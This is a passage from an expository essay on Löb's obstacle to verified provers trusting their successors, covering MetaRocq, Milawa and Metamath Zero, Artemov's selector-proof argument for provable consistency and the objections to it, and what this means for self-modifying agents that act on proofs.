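MetaRocq instead assumes normalisation, the one fact that supplies the logical strength it needs. Normalisation implies that Rocq without added axioms is consistent. If a consistent theory proves a statement such as "for every m, the file is intact at time m", where a program can check each m, then the statement is true. If the check failed for some m, the theory could carry out the same calculation and contradict itself. An agent that assumes normalisation could therefore trust a successor's proofs of such safety statements if the successor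 uses plain Rocq, but not if the successor also assumes normalisation.

MetaRocq's checker can check proofs that use the normalisation axiom, because an axiom behaves like a variable during evaluation and MetaRocq also assumes normalisation for programs with variables. But the argument from normalisation to consistency works only for programs without variables, so it does not rule out a contradiction that comes from the axiom.

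Of the five methods, only model polymorphism lets the agent conclude φ while the successor uses the same logic and can require the same kind of proof from its own successors. It depends on the hierarchy of large types. Each replacement uses up a level, so a successor can guarantee fewer further updates than its predecessor could, even though both use the same logic.

The theorem planned for Metamath Zero states only that the checker follows its rules. An agent could prove this about a successor of any strength, because the claim does not depend on whether the successor's axioms are true, but for the same reason the agent learns little from it. A human reader can add the belief that Peano arithmetic proves only truths, but if an agent that reasons in Peano arithmetic adds this belief to its axioms, it still cannot trust a successor that has the same enlarged set. Milawa differs in that its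 kernel goes on to act on such a theorem about a checker.

### Artemov's uniform procedure

Sergei Artemov, a logician at the City University of New York, disputes that any barrier exists. In *The Provability of Consistency* (2019), he argued that Peano arithmetic (PA) proves its own consistency when consistency is stated properly. His *Serial Properties, Selector Proofs, and the Provability of Consistency* (2024) gives a shorter version of the argument and connects it to David Hilbert, whose programme of the 1920s called for consistency proofs.

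On Artemov's reading of Hilbert, the consistency of a theory is a series of claims, one for each finite derivation: this derivation does not end in a contradiction. A proof of consistency is then a procedure that produces a proof of the claim for any given derivation, together with a proof that the procedure always works. Artemov calls the pair a selector proof. Write C(d) for "the number d does not code a PA proof of 0 = 1". A selector proof in PA consists of a function s that a program can compute and a PA proof of

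for every d, s(d) codes a PA proof of ⌜C(d)⌝.

Mathematicians often argue this way without naming it. For example, complete induction is a separate statement for each formula, and the textbook proof gives a method for deriving the statement for any given formula.

For consistency, the recipe is as follows.

1. Given a derivation d, find a bound n on the number of alternating quantifiers in its formulas.
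2. Construct a predicate Trₙ that defines truth for formulas up to this bound. PA cannot define truth for all its formulas at once, but it can for each n.
3. Prove in PA that the axioms in d are true according to Trₙ and that the rules preserve this, so that every formula in d is true according to Trₙ.
4. Prove that 0 = 1 is not true according to Trₙ. Hence d does not end in 0 = 1.

PA proves that this recipe succeeds for every d, or ∀d □C(d) in the notation of the earlier sections. Con(PA) is the same statement without the box, ∀d C(d), and PA does not prove it.

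Artemov replies that Con(PA) demands too much. PA has nonstandard models, which contain infinite elements besides the ordinary numbers, and in some of them such an element satisfies PA's definition of a proof of 0 = 1, although it corresponds to no actual derivation. In *Provability of Consistency* (2026), Artemov concludes that formal systems face no logical barrier to verifying their own derivations, and that the remaining problems of reliable AI lie in engineering, alignment and formal verification. In 2024 he had already claimed to eliminate "reflection towers", in which each theory needs a stronger one to justify it. Grobner (2026), in *Uniformity of Consistency in Arithmetic and Gödel's Second Incompleteness Theorem*, extends the construction to ZF.

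On a mailing list about the foundations of mathematics, Chow (2019), in *Forward*, objected that logicians had long known results of this kind. For any finite set of ZF's axioms, for example, ZF proves that the set has a model. Chow also rejected the argument from nonstandard models, using the example of the claim that 42 is not the sum of three cubes, which was then an open question. If PA could not prove the formal version, some nonstandard model would contain three infinite integers whose cubes add up to 42. One could then complain that the formal sentence demands more than the claim about ordinary integers, but the same complaint would apply to almost any formal statement in number theory. Chow did grant that Gödel's theorem is strictly about the formula Con(PA), and that conclusions about consistency itself require a further assumption.

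Heck (2019), in *Notes on "Artemov Consistency"*, raised a more damaging objection. The weak theory IΣ₁ proves that T proves every C(n), where C now refers to proofs in T, for every theory T that contains a little arithmetic. The argument has two cases:

- If T has a proof of 0 = 1, then T proves everything, including C(n).
- If T has no such proof, then n does not code one. A finite calculation shows this, and T can carry out the calculation, so T proves C(n).

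It works even when T is PA plus the axiom 0 = 1. Heck compared the result to consistency in Rosser's sense, which is too weak to be useful.

Artemov answered that he had discussed this notion only to reject it. Heck replied that the informal proof in Artemov's paper, once formalised, is a proof of the same statement. In 2024 Artemov said that a procedure relying on Heck's first case produces fake proofs, and he required the procedure to come from a genuine informal argument. He conceded that recognising such an argument takes judgement, but pointed out that preferring Con(PA) to Rosser's formula does too. Grobner turned the requirement into a definition, under which the procedure must extract the axioms that d uses and rely on a proof that they are consistent.

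The stricter definition does not answer Heck. Artemov and Grobner both state their results for theories that extend PA, and neither result requires the theory to be consistent. If T is PA with the added axiom 0 = 1, then T proves that this axiom is true according to Trₙ, because T proves the axiom, and the four steps still work. Only the informal argument fails, since 0 = 1 is false. Artemov accepts that the value of such a proof depends on how much one already trusts T. The formal part therefore provides no evidence that T is consistent, just as Milawa's fidelity claim would provide none if Level 1 were inconsistent.

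Gadsby's *Properties of Selector Proofs* (2025) makes the resemblance to Milawa precise. A theory T has a selector proof of the consistency of a theory W exactly when T proves "if T is consistent, then W is consistent". Gadsby credits this result to Ignjatović. When W is T itself, the implication is trivial. When W is T with Con(T) as an axiom, T cannot prove the implication, because W would then prove its own consistency. Taishi Kurahashi and Morgan Sinclaire each noticed this limit for PA in 2019.

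Milawa's fidelity claim yields an implication of the same kind. If Level 2 accepted a proof of 0 = 1, Level 1 would have one too, so Level 2 is consistent if Level 1 is. The parts also match Artemov's, since Davis's builders turn any Level 2 proof into a Level 1 proof, and the proof of the fidelity claim shows that they always succeed. The main difference is that the builders return a proof of whatever φ Level 2 accepted, whereas Artemov's procedure returns only a proof that d does not end in 0 = 1. Davis also never presented his result as a proof that Milawa's logic is consistent.

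Artemov's method does not help an agent to delegate. Gadsby lists a related theorem, due to Feferman, that T proves □(x is a proof of φ → φ) for every x and every φ. Once the agent has a particular proof x, it can conclude φ, but it could always have done that by checking x. To approve a successor in advance, it needs φ for every proof the successor might find, which requires dropping the box for every x at once. Grobner says that selector proofs in general provide no way to get from provability to truth. Artemov's claim about self-verifying AI therefore holds only for checking one derivation at a time, which Löb's theorem never prevented.

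### How much the obstacle matters

All this work could be read to mean that Löb's theorem hardly matters in practice. Carneiro comes close to this view when he calls the Gödelian limit on Metamath Zero technical, as does Sozeau when he traces Rocq's bugs to programming errors and interactions between features. The Open Philanthropy reviewers who expected real AI agents to reason with probabilities or heuristics took a similar view. In the forum exchange *Here's a concrete way you could try to get stable self-modification*, a commenter proposed requiring a safety proof with every modification, and did not mind losing the safe modifications that have no proof. The reply was that MIRI's work starts from this same strategy, and that the difficulty is proving the safety of a successor that will also rely on proofs, rather than losing those modifications.

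The history of the provers mostly supports this reading. None of the false proofs in Rocq or Lean described above came from an axiom added to get around Gödel's or Löb's theorem. The universe of sets that HOL needs is a weaker assumption than the set theory most mathematicians use. In dependent type theory, though, the obstacle has caused difficulties. MetaRocq has to assume normalisation, which holds only if the unverified guard check is right, and the lack of a normalisation proof ruled out one way of handling η-conversion. The 2026 method of Carneiro, Coquand and colleagues may remove the second difficulty.

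On the other reading, a person supplied the missing strength in each of these projects, and an agent on its own would have no one to supply it. The usual starting point for this problem is *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)* (2013), in which Yudkowsky and Herreshoff tried the most straightforward formalism for agents that approve highly similar agents and ran into the Löbian obstacle. Fallenstein and Soares took up the problem in their 2015 report on Vingean reflection. Neither work draws on the history of verified provers, most of which came later, so the argument from that history extends their concern.

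The history broadly fits the claim, since Harrison, Kumar and colleagues, and the MetaRocq team all chose an extra assumption. Davis added no axiom, but *Milawa*, the project's page, acknowledges that his dissertation at some level simply assumes the kernel is correct. Carneiro leaves belief in Peano arithmetic to the reader.

It is less clear that an agent would lack such a source. The people who accepted these axioms had no proof of them either, but relied on long use without a contradiction and on an understanding of the intended model. An agent able to weigh such evidence could accept the axioms for the same reasons. Demski and colleagues cite Stuart Armstrong's observation that the obstacle does not apply to agents that reason probabilistically, but they add that he gave no positive result from this, and their own results are sketches. Designers can also supply the strength once and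 for all, as an infinite hierarchy of types or as a fixed rule like Milawa's. The objection therefore applies mainly to agents that act only on proofs and must justify each successor by the same standard as any other action.

Verified provers cannot show how such an agent would fare, because a person always reads the final theorem and decides whether to treat "provable" as "true". The Botworld robot would have had to make that decision itself, but nobody seems to have resumed the project since Candle supplied the verified prover it lacked.
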